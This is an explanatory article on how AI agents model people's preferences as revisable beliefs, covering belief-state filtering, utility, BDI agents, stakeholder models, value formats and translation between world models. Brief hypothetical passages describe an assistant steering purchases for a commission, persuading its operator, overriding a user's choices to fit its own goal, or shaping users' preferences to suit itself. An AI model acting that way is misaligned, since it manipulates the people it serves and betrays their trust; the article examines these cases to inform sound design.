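# How an AI System Represents Other People's Preferences: World Models and Stakeholder Models Held as Beliefs

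## What it means to hold a model of people as a belief

A stakeholder model is an artificial agent's representation of what a person affected by its actions wants, knows and tends to do. The agent usually also has a world model, which represents the state of the world and how it changes, including in response to the agent's own actions. An agent can hold both models as beliefs, meaning uncertain representations that evidence can revise. For example, a household assistant might assign a probability of 0.9 to "the corner shop is open", which is a belief about the world, and 0.7 to "Ana wants a quiet evening", which is a belief about Ana. The two beliefs have the same form, and neither is a goal. The approach depends on keeping such beliefs separate from goals, and much of the difficulty is that people's wants are harder to observe than shops' opening hours.

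### Agents, stakeholders and preferences

An agent is a system that perceives its environment, reasons about it and acts in it. Poole and Mackworth (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, apply the word to everything from a thermostat to a team of mobile robots. In the section *Acting with Reasoning*, they define a model of the world as a representation of its state at a particular time, of its dynamics, or of both. For a corner shop, the state includes whether it is open now, and the dynamics include its tendency to close around six. An agent with a perfect model of both could predict the future without observing it. In practice, a world model needs regular correction from observation. For example, a robot that tracks its position from its own movements alone soon loses its place, because its wheels slip and the small errors add up.

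People are part of an agent's environment. *On some foundational aspects of human centered Artificial Intelligence* (Serafini, Barbosa and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that can directly access its own internal state but not the states of the people around it. The agent learns about people's states only through observations, whose probabilities depend on those states. The paper also requires the agent's actions to be relevant to people, but notes that relevance is hard to define. For example, a domestic robot that plugs itself in to recharge can affect the resident indirectly by draining the home's solar battery, leaving them unable to cook dinner. The resident is a stakeholder, meaning a person or organisation that the agent's actions affect, whether or not they have given it instructions. When the stakeholder is the person the agent works for or is talking to, the stakeholder model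 is a user model.

A model of people includes their preferences, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences treats as subjective comparisons of the form "Agent A prefers X to Y". A utility function turns these comparisons into numbers, with higher numbers for the outcomes a person prefers. Expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by each outcome's probability.

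Suppose Ana asks her assistant where to buy bread. Bread from the corner shop is worth 10 to her, a wasted walk is worth 0, and bread from a distant supermarket, which is certainly open, is worth 6. If the corner shop is open with probability 0.9, the expected utility of walking there is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, so it is a better choice than the supermarket. The assistant could be wrong about the probability, which is a belief about the world, or about the utilities, which are beliefs about Ana.

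### Hidden states and belief states

The assistant cannot see the shop, so whether it is open is a hidden state, meaning a fact that matters to the decision but that the agent can only infer. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) begins with a robot in an office building where many corridors look alike. The robot might be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh. A single estimate with a margin of error cannot represent this belief, because averaging the two floors would place the robot between them, where it almost certainly is not.

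Kaelbling and colleagues give the robot a belief state, which is a probability distribution over everything the robot cannot observe directly, given all it has observed and done. A lost robot needs to know how uncertain it is to decide whether to stop and read a sign. Storing only the most probable state would take less memory but lose that information. The robot can also discard its history, because if it has computed the belief state correctly, more detail about past actions or observations would add nothing about the present.

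Engineers call the rule for revising a belief state filtering. In words, the new belief is proportional to the probability of the observation times the old belief carried forward in time. In symbols:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

Here b(s) is the old probability of state s, and a is the action the agent has just taken. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the world moves from s to s′ after that action. The sum runs over every possible starting state and gives the probability of s′ before the agent accounts for the observation. O(o | s′, a), the observation model or likelihood, is the probability of observing o if the world is now in state s′. The sign ∝ means that the agent then divides each result by their total so that the new probabilities add up to one. Statisticians call the belief before the observation the prior and the belief after it the posterior.

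In the shop example, the assistant assigns a probability of 0.9 to the shop being open at half past five. Over the next half hour, an open shop has a 0.3 chance of closing, and a closed shop stays closed. The assistant then phones, and nobody answers. We assume that one in five calls to an open shop goes unanswered, compared with nine in ten calls to a closed one.

| | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|
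| Old belief | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Old belief carried forward half an hour | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Probability of an unanswered call | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Carried-forward belief × probability of the call | 0.126 | 0.333 |
| New belief, after dividing by the total of 0.459 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

The fall from 0.90 to 0.63 is due to time alone, before the assistant has observed anything, and the rest is due to the silent phone. The expected utility of walking to the corner shop is now 2.7, so the assistant should send Ana to the supermarket.

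Not seeing something can also be an observation. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in a corridor of four squares, where the third is the goal and the other three look identical. The robot starts with a probability of one third on each of the three ordinary squares. Its moves succeed nine times in ten and otherwise go the opposite way. It moves east and does not see the goal, so its belief across the four squares becomes 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. It moves east again, still does not see the goal, and its belief becomes 0.10, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The robot is now fairly confident that it is at the eastern end, because if it had been in the second square, the last move would probably have taken it to the goal. Some probability always stays on the other ordinary squares, since any move might have failed.

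"Belief" is a better word here than "knowledge", which in ordinary English implies truth. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) makes this choice explicitly. It requires a system's beliefs to give information only about the likely state of the environment, and points out that a program may contain assumptions, such as the accuracy of a sensor, that sometimes fail in practice. The figure of one missed call in five is such an assumption. If the shop's staff never pick up during the evening rush, the assistant will reach the wrong conclusion even though its arithmetic is correct.

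Models are also always incomplete. The two-state model of the shop omits whether any bread is left, and a model of a person has to omit far more. Poole and Mackworth add that which model of the world is best usually depends on what the agent will do with it. Calling a representation a "belief" describes its role in a system and leaves open whether language models have beliefs at all.

### Believing that Ana wants something, and wanting it for her

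"Ana wants a quiet evening" is a belief about Ana. It is true or false, and evidence can count for or against it. An agent that wants Ana to have a quiet evening has a goal, which is neither true nor false and which the agent acts to achieve. The two are easy to confuse because both are described with the word "want", which refers to Ana's desire in the belief and the agent's own in the goal.

Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, summarises the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's illustration of the difference. A man goes round a shop filling his basket from a list, while a detective follows him and writes down what he takes. If either list does not match the basket, the detective corrects his list, but the shopper changes what is in the basket. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* describes it as a common way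 to separate belief-like attitudes, such as suspecting and expecting, from desire-like ones, such as wishing and hoping.

Suppose Ana puts on loud music at eight o'clock. An agent that holds "Ana wants a quiet evening" as a belief should lower the probability it assigns to that belief. An agent that has a quiet evening for Ana as its goal has a reason to turn the music down, which Ana would be right to find maddening. It would be changing the world to fit its record, as the shopper does, when it should be changing its record to fit the world, as the detective does.

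Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, dispute the philosophical version of this distinction, arguing that direction of fit fails as an account of what beliefs and desires are. The engineering version does not depend on a theory of the human mind, because the separation is built into the agent's design. A formal agent of the kind Kaelbling and colleagues describe stores a probability distribution and a reward function as separate objects, and the filtering rule updates only the distribution. We cannot assume the same clean division in a system that nobody designed part by part, such as a trained neural network.

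Accurate beliefs about people don't guarantee good goals, or vice versa. A con artist needs an accurate model of the victim and uses it to make the fraud work better. A machine could also understand people well and have bad goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* because some readers thought it claimed that superintelligent machines would struggle to understand or predict human values. He explained that the essay's point concerned how much it takes to get such a machine to want the right things. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* is less pessimistic about current systems. It questions one argument that advanced AI will be catastrophic, on the grounds that developers first train these systems on vast amounts of human writing, so the systems need to understand concepts such as helpfulness and honesty very early.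 It also concedes that a system can know what these concepts mean without being motivated by them.

The opposite case is an assistant that means well but has the facts wrong. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, imagines an assistant that buys apples because it thinks its operator likes them, when the operator actually prefers oranges. Christiano counts this assistant as aligned because it is trying to do what the operator wants. Its decision to buy apples follows from that aim combined with a false belief. Knowing more about the operator would make it a better assistant but, under this definition, no more aligned.

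Christiano grants that a broader definition of alignment, which would count the mistake about oranges as a failure, is also defensible. The distinction is also less clear when an assistant has very little ability. If it cannot recognise its operator, it may be meaningless to ask whose wishes it is trying to follow. Christiano also thinks the phrase "what the operator wants" needs more clarifying than the word "trying".

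If an assistant buys apples for an operator who wanted oranges, the operator may not be able to tell whether it was mistaken or disloyal. Telling a mistaken assistant about the oranges solves the problem. If the assistant bought apples because the grocer pays it a commission, the same information improves its model of the operator but doesn't remove its incentive to buy apples. The better model may even help it argue more persuasively for apples.

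### Fixing a reward in advance

Much of planning theory does not give agents beliefs about preferences. In the framework of Kaelbling and colleagues, the designer supplies a reward function R(s, a), which assigns a number to taking action a in state s. The agent may be very uncertain about which state it is in, but it is never uncertain about what counts as success. Poole and Mackworth observe that an agent's preferences are often those of its designer, and that the agent need not represent them explicitly. Their thermostat acts to keep a room pleasant for its occupants but contains no representation of them, so it cannot detect that one of them is shivering at the chosen temperature.

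The alternative is to include Ana's preferences in the hidden state, which then has two parts, w for the facts about the world and θ (theta) for her preferences. The reward becomes U(w, θ), a measure of how good the situation w is for someone with preferences θ. The same filtering rule updates the agent's beliefs about both parts. It treats what Ana says and does as an observation, and the observation model gives the probability of that observation under each candidate θ. When she puts on loud music, the agent revises its estimate of θ, whereas an agent with a fixed reward for quiet would conclude only that the evening is going badly.

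The two designs also differ in which questions an agent has reason to ask. In this framework, asking is an action like any other: it takes time and may provide information. An agent with a fixed reward may benefit from asking Ana whether the shop is open, but it has no reason to ask what she would like, because no answer could change R.

An agent that holds preferences as beliefs still depends on choices made in advance. It has a fixed aim, to do well by Ana whatever θ turns out to be, and the designer chooses the form of U, the observation model and the range of possibilities for θ. If that range contains only "quiet evening" and "company at home", no amount of evidence will make the agent conclude that Ana would like to go out. An advantage of a fixed reward is that a designer can inspect it and test the agent against it. For a narrow task where everyone agrees on what success is, uncertainty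 about the reward mostly adds computation. The case for treating preferences as beliefs is strongest when the designer has never met the person or when what the person wants changes with the situation, both of which are routine for an assistant that serves many people.

### Where the idea came from

The mathematics of belief states comes from operations research, the study of optimal decisions in industry and logistics, and Kaelbling and colleagues wrote partly to connect that literature with artificial intelligence. By then another tradition already separated beliefs from goals in working software. In Rao and Georgeff's belief-desire-intention agents, beliefs hold information about the environment, desires hold objectives and their priorities, and intentions record the currently chosen course of action. Their application was OASIS, an air-traffic management system then on trial at Sydney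 airport. Such a system receives wind readings from only some aircraft, at some times and places, so it has to maintain an estimate of the wind that no single reading can provide. It keeps its objectives, such as landing a given flight at 19:00, in a separate component.

In user modelling, the Lumiere project of 1998 used Bayesian methods, which revise probabilities in the light of evidence, to infer the goals and needs of people using software. *Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions* (Milch and Koller, 2013; first presented in 2000) lists Lumiere among the systems in which a human expert specified how likely a person was to take each action. The paper proposes deriving those probabilities instead. If the person is rational, a program can work out which action has the highest expected utility given what that person has observed, and then treat the person's actual behaviour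 as evidence.

One example is an international crisis in which American analysts think an anthrax vaccine has a 0.8 probability of being effective. Iraq may have tested the vaccine and may know better. In the model, it would be irrational for Iraq to buy anthrax unless it had seen the vaccine fail. Satellites then detect a fire at an old Iraqi weapons plant, which is strong evidence that Iraq is building a missile to carry anthrax. This suggests that Iraq has bought anthrax, and therefore that the vaccine does not work. The analysts' confidence in the vaccine drops below 0.8 because of what they have inferred from Iraq's behaviour. The system can also handle beliefs about beliefs, such as whether Iraq thinks there is at least a 0.3 chance that the United States will become 90 per cent sure of the purchase.

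This version assumed that everyone knew what Iraq wanted. Milch and Koller relaxed that assumption by adding "preference nodes", hidden variables that change how much a decision-maker values an outcome. One such node represents Iraq's aversion to doing business with criminal arms dealers, which can be high or low. A high aversion makes the purchase less attractive to Iraq. Iraq knows its own aversion but the United States has to infer it, so the United States holds a stakeholder's preference as a belief, in about the simplest form possible. The values had to be coarse because the standard algorithms could not handle a continuous scale at that point in the model.

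Milch and Koller's model also assumes that all parties start from the same prior probabilities, so that they disagree only because they have observed different things, and that the decision-maker reasons perfectly. They list both assumptions as limitations. A hurried or confused person does not reason perfectly, and a model that assumes they do can treat a slip as a preference.

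## Deciding whom and what to represent

Before an agent observes anything, its designer has to decide which people it will model, what it will record about them and in what form. Later evidence cannot add a person or a preference that the designer left out.

### Which people get a model

The user is the obvious first choice, but an action taken for the user often affects somebody else. *Elessar* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2020) describes personal agents that each have exactly one primary user and any number of other stakeholders. Its example is Gimli, a phone app that decides who may see its user's location. Frank has committed to telling his mother where he is when he is away from home. In Times Square he meets his uncle Harold, who has forbidden him to publish Harold's location. Anything the app reveals about Frank now reveals something about Harold too, so Harold is a stakeholder while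 the two are together. In Singh's *Engineering Ethical Multiagent Systems*, an agent's secondary stakeholders can also change with the context.

Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020), in *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems*, count organisations as stakeholders. When a phone rings in a library, the stakeholders are the caller, the person called, the people nearby and the library, which wants its readers' phones silent. The paper calls a stakeholder a "principal" only if they act within the system. When a hospital transfers a patient, the doctors and nurses are principals and the patient usually is not. An agent that learns from what people do will therefore collect far less evidence about the patient, who has the most at stake, than about the staff.

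A broad definition of "stakeholder" can be applied narrowly. Gimli counts only the user's companions. Murukannaiah and colleagues also describe Charlie, who is visually impaired. When he travels, his agent photographs his surroundings and sends the pictures to his friends. The example deals with the trade-off between Charlie's safety and his privacy, but leaves out the passers-by in the photographs. An agent could hardly keep a detailed model of each of them, and they might object to the model more than to the photograph. General rules about photographing strangers are an easier way to take them into account.

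Designers also have to choose whether to model people separately or as a group. Suppose Ana and her partner Ben have agreed that whoever gets home first cooks, and each cooks on half of evenings. Two independent models would predict that both cook on a quarter of evenings (0.5 × 0.5), but they never both cook on the same evening. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) explains that a joint model can capture such correlations but grows quickly. If each person has five options, two people have 25 joint choices and four people have 625.

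### Separating the world, the rules and the people

Ajmeri and colleagues divide an agent's representation into three parts, which supply a decision module.

| Part | What it holds | Example from Gimli |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Contexts and available actions | Frank is in Times Square with Harold, and the app can share his location with everyone, with common friends or with Grace alone |
| Social model | Norms and sanctions | Frank's commitment to Grace, and Harold's prohibition |
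| User model | Goals and values | Frank wants to stay in touch, and cares about pleasure, recognition, privacy and security |

A norm in this system links two people under a condition. In Frank's commitment, Frank is the subject, Grace is the object, being away from home is the trigger, and keeping her informed is the content. Sanctions are other people's reactions when somebody keeps or breaks a norm. Singh calls the third part a "stakeholder model", which is a better name because this part must also cover Harold. The version by Murukannaiah and colleagues adds the user's beliefs and "ethical posture", meaning how the agent should respond to the value preferences of other people its actions affect.

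The division determines how much the agent can understand about each person. In Singh's worked version of the example, Frank's aunt Hope takes Harold's place, and the calculation includes values for Frank and Hope but none for Grace. Grace's interest enters only through Frank's commitment. If Frank were in trouble and Grace would want to know more than his location, the agent would have no model of her to infer that from. But a norm applies even to people the agent knows nothing about, which makes the social model useful for bystanders.

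Values here are broad things people care about, such as privacy or pleasure, and their order of importance can depend on the situation. Ajmeri and colleagues therefore store each ordering with its context. For Frank's trip to a mathematics competition, the entries are:

(pleasure ≻ privacy, Olympiad), (recognition ≻ privacy, Olympiad)

The sign ≻ means "matters more than". The entries apply only to Frank's priorities in the competition. The system assumes that a person's orderings contain no cycles within one context, so Frank cannot rank pleasure above privacy, privacy above security and security above pleasure. An ordering can reverse between contexts. Charlie ranks safety above privacy when he travels, but if his trusted friend Dave is with him, Charlie's agent does not need to give up any privacy by sending pictures.

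These entries have no probabilities attached, so a design that treats them as beliefs has to add probabilities. Suppose Charlie's agent assigns a probability of 0.8 to "Charlie ranks safety above privacy" when he travels alone and 0.3 when he travels with Dave. If the agent is 60 per cent sure that the person beside Charlie is Dave, the probability that Charlie ranks safety first is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.5. A better look at the person's face could remove some of this uncertainty without the agent learning anything new about Charlie's values.

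### What goes into a model of one person

Albrecht and Stone define a model of another agent as a function that takes part of the interaction history and predicts something about that agent, such as its next action, type, goal or beliefs. Different kinds of information about Ana support different predictions.

Habits are the simplest to record. If Ana has gone out for bread on 18 of the last 20 weekdays, the agent can estimate a 0.9 probability that she will go today. Albrecht and Stone call this approach policy reconstruction. Its predictions improve if the agent keeps separate counts for different circumstances, but the number of counts then grows rapidly. If each observation has ten possible values and the agent considers the last three observations, it needs up to 1,000 separate distributions. Recorded habits are also of little use in new situations. If the corner shop closes for good,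 the agent has no counts showing where Ana goes instead. A model of her preferences is more useful here, because the agent can work out which of the remaining shops would suit her, provided she chooses more or less rationally.

Stable characteristics, such as being vegetarian or using a wheelchair, let an agent predict a lot about a person from little information. In what Albrecht and Stone call type-based reasoning, the agent starts with a list of possible types of person and works out how likely each is from what the person does. This can be very fast if the list includes the right type. Otherwise, the agent may predict badly and can't detect the problem from its probabilities, which add up to one even when every type on the list is wrong.

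Goals are more temporary than preferences. Flour, eggs and a cake tin on the counter suggest that Ana is baking, and a record of that goal should expire when the cake comes out of the oven. An agent that confuses goals with preferences will see her buy a dozen eggs and conclude that she likes eggs. Albrecht and Stone report that most methods for recognising goals assume the person does not know that anyone is watching. This is a weakness for assistants, because Ana knows that hers is there.

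The model must also represent Ana's beliefs about the world, including the false ones. Suppose the agent knows that the shop closes at six, and Ana thinks it closes at eight. At seven she puts on her coat and picks up the bread bag. If the agent represents only its own beliefs about the world, it has to explain her behaviour by her wants, and may wrongly conclude that she wants to go to a closed shop. If it stores "Ana believes the shop is open" separately from "the shop is closed", it can predict that she will walk there and tell her it is closed before she leaves.

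*Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025) describes a design from Meta that pairs a physical world model with a "mental world model" of the people around the agent. For each person, the agent keeps text descriptions of their attention, short-term and long-term memory, short-term intentions, long-term goals, emotions, and beliefs about the physical world and other people's mental states. One proposed use is to notice when someone is wrong about where an object is and predict what they will do as a result.

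The list covers a person's current thoughts in detail but has no separate entry for preferences, although Fung and colleagues mention reasoning about values and preferences among the benefits. They say designers can add or remove entries to suit the application. They also acknowledge that language models have difficulty reasoning about other people's mental states, and that some existing tests allow only a narrow range of interactions. The paper is therefore better evidence of what designers now want systems to represent than of how well systems can represent it.

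### Beliefs about beliefs

The last item on Meta's list allows one person's model to contain another's. Suppose Ana is choosing a film to watch with Ben. She would rather see a comedy but mainly wants Ben to enjoy himself, and she thinks he wants a thriller. In fact, he wants a comedy too. An agent that knows only what each of them wants will predict a comedy and see no reason to speak up. If it also represents what Ana thinks Ben wants, it can predict that she will choose a thriller even though they would both prefer a comedy.

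This nesting has no limit in principle, since Ben may have views about what Ana thinks he wants. Albrecht and Stone describe the usual solution, which is to stop at a fixed depth. To predict Ana's choice, the agent simulates her decision, which requires simulating her prediction of Ben's choice, and so on. At the lowest level it assumes something simple, such as that every action is equally likely, and then passes the answers back up. The number of cases multiplies when the agent is unsure whom it is simulating. With three possible versions of the other person at each level, it has to consider three cases at the first level, nine at the second and 27 at the third.

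People do not seem to use many levels of nested reasoning. Albrecht and Stone report that Camerer and colleagues fitted a model of such reasoning to a large collection of human game play and found an average depth of 1.5 levels. In experiments by de Weerd and colleagues with artificial players, reasoning deeper than two levels brought no significant benefit in settings such as repeated rock-paper-scissors and negotiation.

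Both results come from games, and everyday situations occasionally require more depth. If Ana is planning a surprise party, the agent has to track what she thinks Ben knows about her plans. It doesn't need that depth when she is buying bread. One method in the survey skips branches that are unlikely to have much influence on the agent's final choice, which is more sensible than using the same depth in every situation.

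### Choosing a format

The same fact about Ana can take several forms, which differ in what they can express and in what they demand of the designer.

| Format | Possible entry about Ana | What it expresses well | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on features | Quiet 3, company 2 | Trade-offs, including between options she has never met | Ranks every pair of options, whether or not she does |
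| Conditional orderings | On weeknights, quiet ≻ company | Dependence on context | Many entries, and no measure of strength |
| Arguments | "It is after ten and Ana has asked for quiet then, so the music must stop" | Reasons, exceptions and whose they are | Somebody has to write the rules |
| Learned vector | A list of several hundred numbers | Patterns that nobody thought to name | Hard to inspect or correct |
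| Sentences | "Ana likes company at weekends unless she is tired" | Almost anything | No fixed way to turn the words into probabilities |

Weights are compact because the agent can score any evening it can describe by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. But a single pair of weights cannot represent Ana's preferences if she prefers quiet to company on weeknights and company to quiet on Saturdays, because quiet would need both a higher and a lower weight than company. The designer must either give each context its own weights or use orderings that state their context. Singh's examples involve eight places, four kinds of companion, four sharing policies and four values. A full table of scores would contain 512 numbers for each person. Ordering each pair of values in every combination of place and companion would take 192 entries, but these would not show how much more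 one value mattered than another.

An agent that uses scores must also rank every option. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a materially secure one without political freedom. The person may prefer neither and yet not regard the two as equal. If they were equal, a small payment for choosing one would make the person prefer it, but it may not. Representing this requires an interval for each option instead of a single number. If one country is worth between 4 and 8 and the other between 5 and 7, the agent leaves them unranked, and adding 0.1 to either makes no difference.

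A gap in a person's preferences is different from the agent's uncertainty about them. An agent that assigns a probability of 0.5 to "she prefers to stay" expects that there is an answer and may look for it. If she has no ranking, more questions will only pester her. A probability distribution over complete rankings cannot represent that possibility, however the agent updates it.

Simple scores are also poorly suited to preferences that depend on the past. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a reward that depends only on the present state and action cannot easily express the wish to keep a promise, because keeping a promise depends on having made one. The designer can add "has promised" to the state, but must anticipate the need for it. Other formats, including temporal logics (formal languages for describing order in time), can express such wishes directly.

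*The Jiminy Advisor*, by Liao, Pardo and colleagues, describes a system that uses arguments and represents each stakeholder as a set of norms. These norms turn facts into obligations, permissions or "institutional facts", such as a noise counting as a disturbance. All the stakeholders share the same plain facts. A dilemma arises when no action can satisfy every obligation.

Suppose Ana's toaster fills the kitchen with smoke. Her landlord requires the household assistant to report smoke, and Ana requires it to keep events in the flat private. The advisor first works out each party's demands separately and finds the conflict. It then considers all the arguments together, with each argument still built from a single party's norms. If the conflict remains, the advisor combines norms from different parties within one argument. For example, suppose the fire service counts toaster smoke as a false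 alarm, and the landlord makes an exception for false alarms. Together these norms remove the duty to report, which neither could do alone. The advisor uses default rules about which stakeholder is most competent in that context only if a conflict still remains.

An agent often has no time to consult everyone while it is running. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes how Jiminy instead uses symbolic stand-ins, or avatars, to supply the stakeholders' arguments. This format tracks which stakeholder supported which decision, and designers can add or remove stakeholders during the system's lifetime. But Liao and colleagues take the norms as given, so their system does not represent how strongly Ana feels about privacy or how sure the agent is that she holds the norm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention weighted versions of argumentation that could handle some of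 this uncertainty.

With learned vectors, nobody has to write norms or choose features. The system adjusts a list of numbers during training until it performs its task well, so the information the numbers retain depends on the task. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) distinguishes six roles that a learned state can play in a world model, including predicting what will happen, holding a belief about what the agent cannot see, and storing what it must remember. Each role determines which information the state keeps and which it discards. The same should be true of vectors that represent people. For example, a vector trained to predict Ana's next purchase need not retain why she makes it.

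A system may also have no separate model of Ana. Albrecht and Stone call this implicit modelling, in which information about another agent is present only in how the modelling agent acts. It can make planning and modelling work together more closely, but an explicit model is easier to inspect and can serve several planners. Experiments are needed to determine whether the vectors inside language models amount to beliefs about a user.

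Meta's design uses sentences, which are readable and can include exceptions that no designer foresaw. But "Ana usually likes company" doesn't specify how often, and two sentences written a month apart may contradict each other. Recording the evidence for each sentence and its scope can reduce these problems.

### Whether preferences are the right thing to record

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that preferences, in any format, contain too little information to represent what people care about, because a comparison between two options does not include the reason for it. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, and an agent that ignores these will predict badly when the options change.

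Suppose Ana always buys bread at the corner shop instead of the supermarket. She may do so because the shop is close, or because she likes to support a local business. Both reasons produce the same preference, but they lead to different predictions about where she will buy bread when a chain bakery opens next door to her.

The paper proposes modelling a decision in three stages: evaluate, commensurate and decide. Evaluation scores each option separately on each value. Commensuration weighs the values against each other in the present context, as far as the person can, and may leave some options unranked. The decision then follows from the result. Suppose the chain bakery scores 9 for convenience and 1 for supporting local business, and the corner shop scores 6 and 8. On a busy weekday Ana gives convenience a weight of 0.8 and local business 0.2, so the bakery wins by 7.4 to 6.4. On Saturday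 the weights are 0.3 and 0.7, and the shop wins by 7.4 to 3.4. Her preference reverses even though her opinion of the two shops stays the same. A model that stored only her preferences would need a separate entry for each day and would not include the reason for either.

The richer model is harder to learn. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that decisions alone may reveal too little about a person's values, and suggest that language models could supply an approximate understanding of concepts such as helpfulness. Murukannaiah and colleagues expect direct questions about values to be of little use, because people's answers to hypothetical moral questions do not predict what they do. De Font-Reaulx, in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, observes that people care about much more than they can show through their actions, so an AI must predict the rest from a limited sample.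 This makes values more useful to model, because a list of past choices alone gives the agent no basis for predicting what else a person cares about.

Another part of the objection is that people's preferences change as they learn, reflect and adapt to what is available. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) emphasises that interaction with an AI system can create preferences. If success means satisfying whatever people say they want, nobody can distinguish a system that respects them from one that has shaped their wants to suit itself. A belief-based design can represent part of this problem, because the filtering rule already allows hidden states, which can include Ana's preferences, to change after the agent acts. The agent could then predict that recommending thrillers every night will give her a taste for thrillers, but the rule does not determine whether it would be acceptable to do so.

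Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI system should follow standards appropriate to its role, and that society should negotiate those standards. For a general assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant. Most of this argument is about what an agent should aim at, and is compatible with modelling preferences as beliefs. They say that such assistants must still learn each user's preferences, and that a good assistant does not assume it knows them for certain. They also accept simple scores for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost. The objection is stronger against a model that records only Ana's choices, especially if the agent will use it for years and in every part of her life.

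### Translating between two pictures of the world

Even a detailed record of Ana's values uses her concepts, which the agent may not share. Suppose she wants bread "without chemicals". In the agent's world model, flour, water, yeast and ascorbic acid are all chemicals, so taking her wish literally would rule out every loaf in the shop.

John Wentworth calls the general difficulty the pointers problem, in an essay of the same name. People's values depend on things in their own model of the world, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, which they infer rather than observe directly. They also care about the things themselves, not just their estimates of them. Ana wants Ben to be happy, not just to look happy to her, so an agent cannot simply aim at whatever she would approve of based on what she sees. Yet some of the things people value may not exist. Wentworth's example is a person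 who values the happiness of ghosts.

If the agent plans with the person's model of the world, it inherits the person's mistakes, but its own model may not contain the things the person cares about. A commenter on the essay replies that people have experience of discovering that something they valued was not real, and that an AI should learn which ways of dealing with such discoveries they would endorse. For Ana, the agent would try to find out what she would want if she knew that ascorbic acid is vitamin C. This leaves the decision to her, but the agent then has to infer her answer to a question she may never have considered.

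*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) offers a mechanical procedure. It was designed for an agent that replaces its own model of the world and needs to carry its utility function across, but the same step could translate a person's. It constructs a map φ from states in the new model to states in the old one, then applies the old utilities to the result:

U_new(x) = Σ_y φ(y | x) U_old(y)

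Here φ(y | x) is the degree to which the new state x corresponds to the old state y. Suppose bread without chemicals is worth 10 to Ana and bread with chemicals is worth 2. If a loaf with added vitamin C corresponds to bread without chemicals with weight 0.7 and to bread with chemicals with weight 0.3, its translated value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6.

The hard part is finding φ. The paper's method is to choose the map that makes the two models' predictions agree as closely as possible after translation, ignoring the labels on the states. This works well for concepts that help predict events, but less well for a concept like "chemicals", which may matter to Ana when she shops but predicts almost nothing about how a loaf behaves.

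*Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions that guarantee translation between two agents that make the same predictions but use different internal concepts. The conditions need only be met approximately. The result is most promising for concepts such as "tree", which correspond to patterns that very different observers could detect. It is less promising where Ana is wrong, because if she expects additives to give her a headache and the agent does not, they no longer make the same predictions.

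Charlie Steiner doubts that there is a separate object to translate. *The AI is the model* considers an AI that represents "Charlie wants to go to the gym". To understand this, the AI needs an abstract model of Charlie and of everything the want refers to, including "go" and "gym" as Charlie understands them. A utility function over all possible histories of the world would be far too large to construct. A compressed version would have to keep using the model of Charlie's world, so Steiner concludes that the values are spread through more or less the whole AI.

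*Finding Goals in the World Model*, a 2022 proposal, takes the opposite approach. It would locate a person inside an AI's learned world model and infer a utility function from what the AI has learned about them, favouring simple functions that the person seems to pursue competently. The proposal does not yet answer Steiner, because its unsolved problems include how to find a person in a neural network's world model and the risk that the network's concepts differ so much from ours that the simplest function would be a strange one.

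Steiner's argument is strongest against extracting everything a person values and handing it to a powerful planner. A household assistant has a smaller task and can ask Ana when it is unsure. It can store "no chemicals" in her own words beside its current translation, "no preservatives", and treat that translation as a belief too. If she sends back the loaf with added vitamin C, the assistant should consider that it has misunderstood "chemicals" before concluding that she has changed her mind.

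## Linking what people want to what they do

When Ana sends back the loaf, she might object to the vitamin C, the loaf might be stale, or she might have ordered it by mistake. The assistant can't tell from the return alone which explanation is more likely. It needs an observation model, an existing view of why people return bread that links the act to her preferences. Observing more of her behaviour cannot replace that model.

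### The noisy-choice rule

The simplest observation model has people always choosing what they most prefer. It fails at the first slip. If Ana once takes the option she likes less, the model gives that event a probability of zero under her true preferences, and the assistant rules them out for good. Researchers usually prefer a softer rule, in which better options are more probable but never certain:

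P(option) = exp(β × U(option)) / Σ exp(β × U(each option))

U is the option's utility, and exp(x) means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The sum covers every option the person is choosing from, so the probabilities add up to one. β (beta), which researchers often call the rationality parameter, sets how closely choices follow utilities.

Suppose Ana can take a fast, expensive train or a slow, cheap one. The assistant does not know whether she cares more about speed or money. The train that suits her is worth 2 to her, the other is worth 0, and β is 1. She picks the train that suits her with probability e² / (e² + e⁰) = 7.39 / 8.39 = 0.881.

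| | Takes the fast train | Takes the slow train |
|---|---|---|
| If Ana wants speed | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| If Ana wants to save money | 0.119 | 0.881 |

The assistant is therefore 7.4 times as likely to see her on the fast train if she wants speed as if she wants to save money, and it uses that ratio in the filtering rule to revise its belief.

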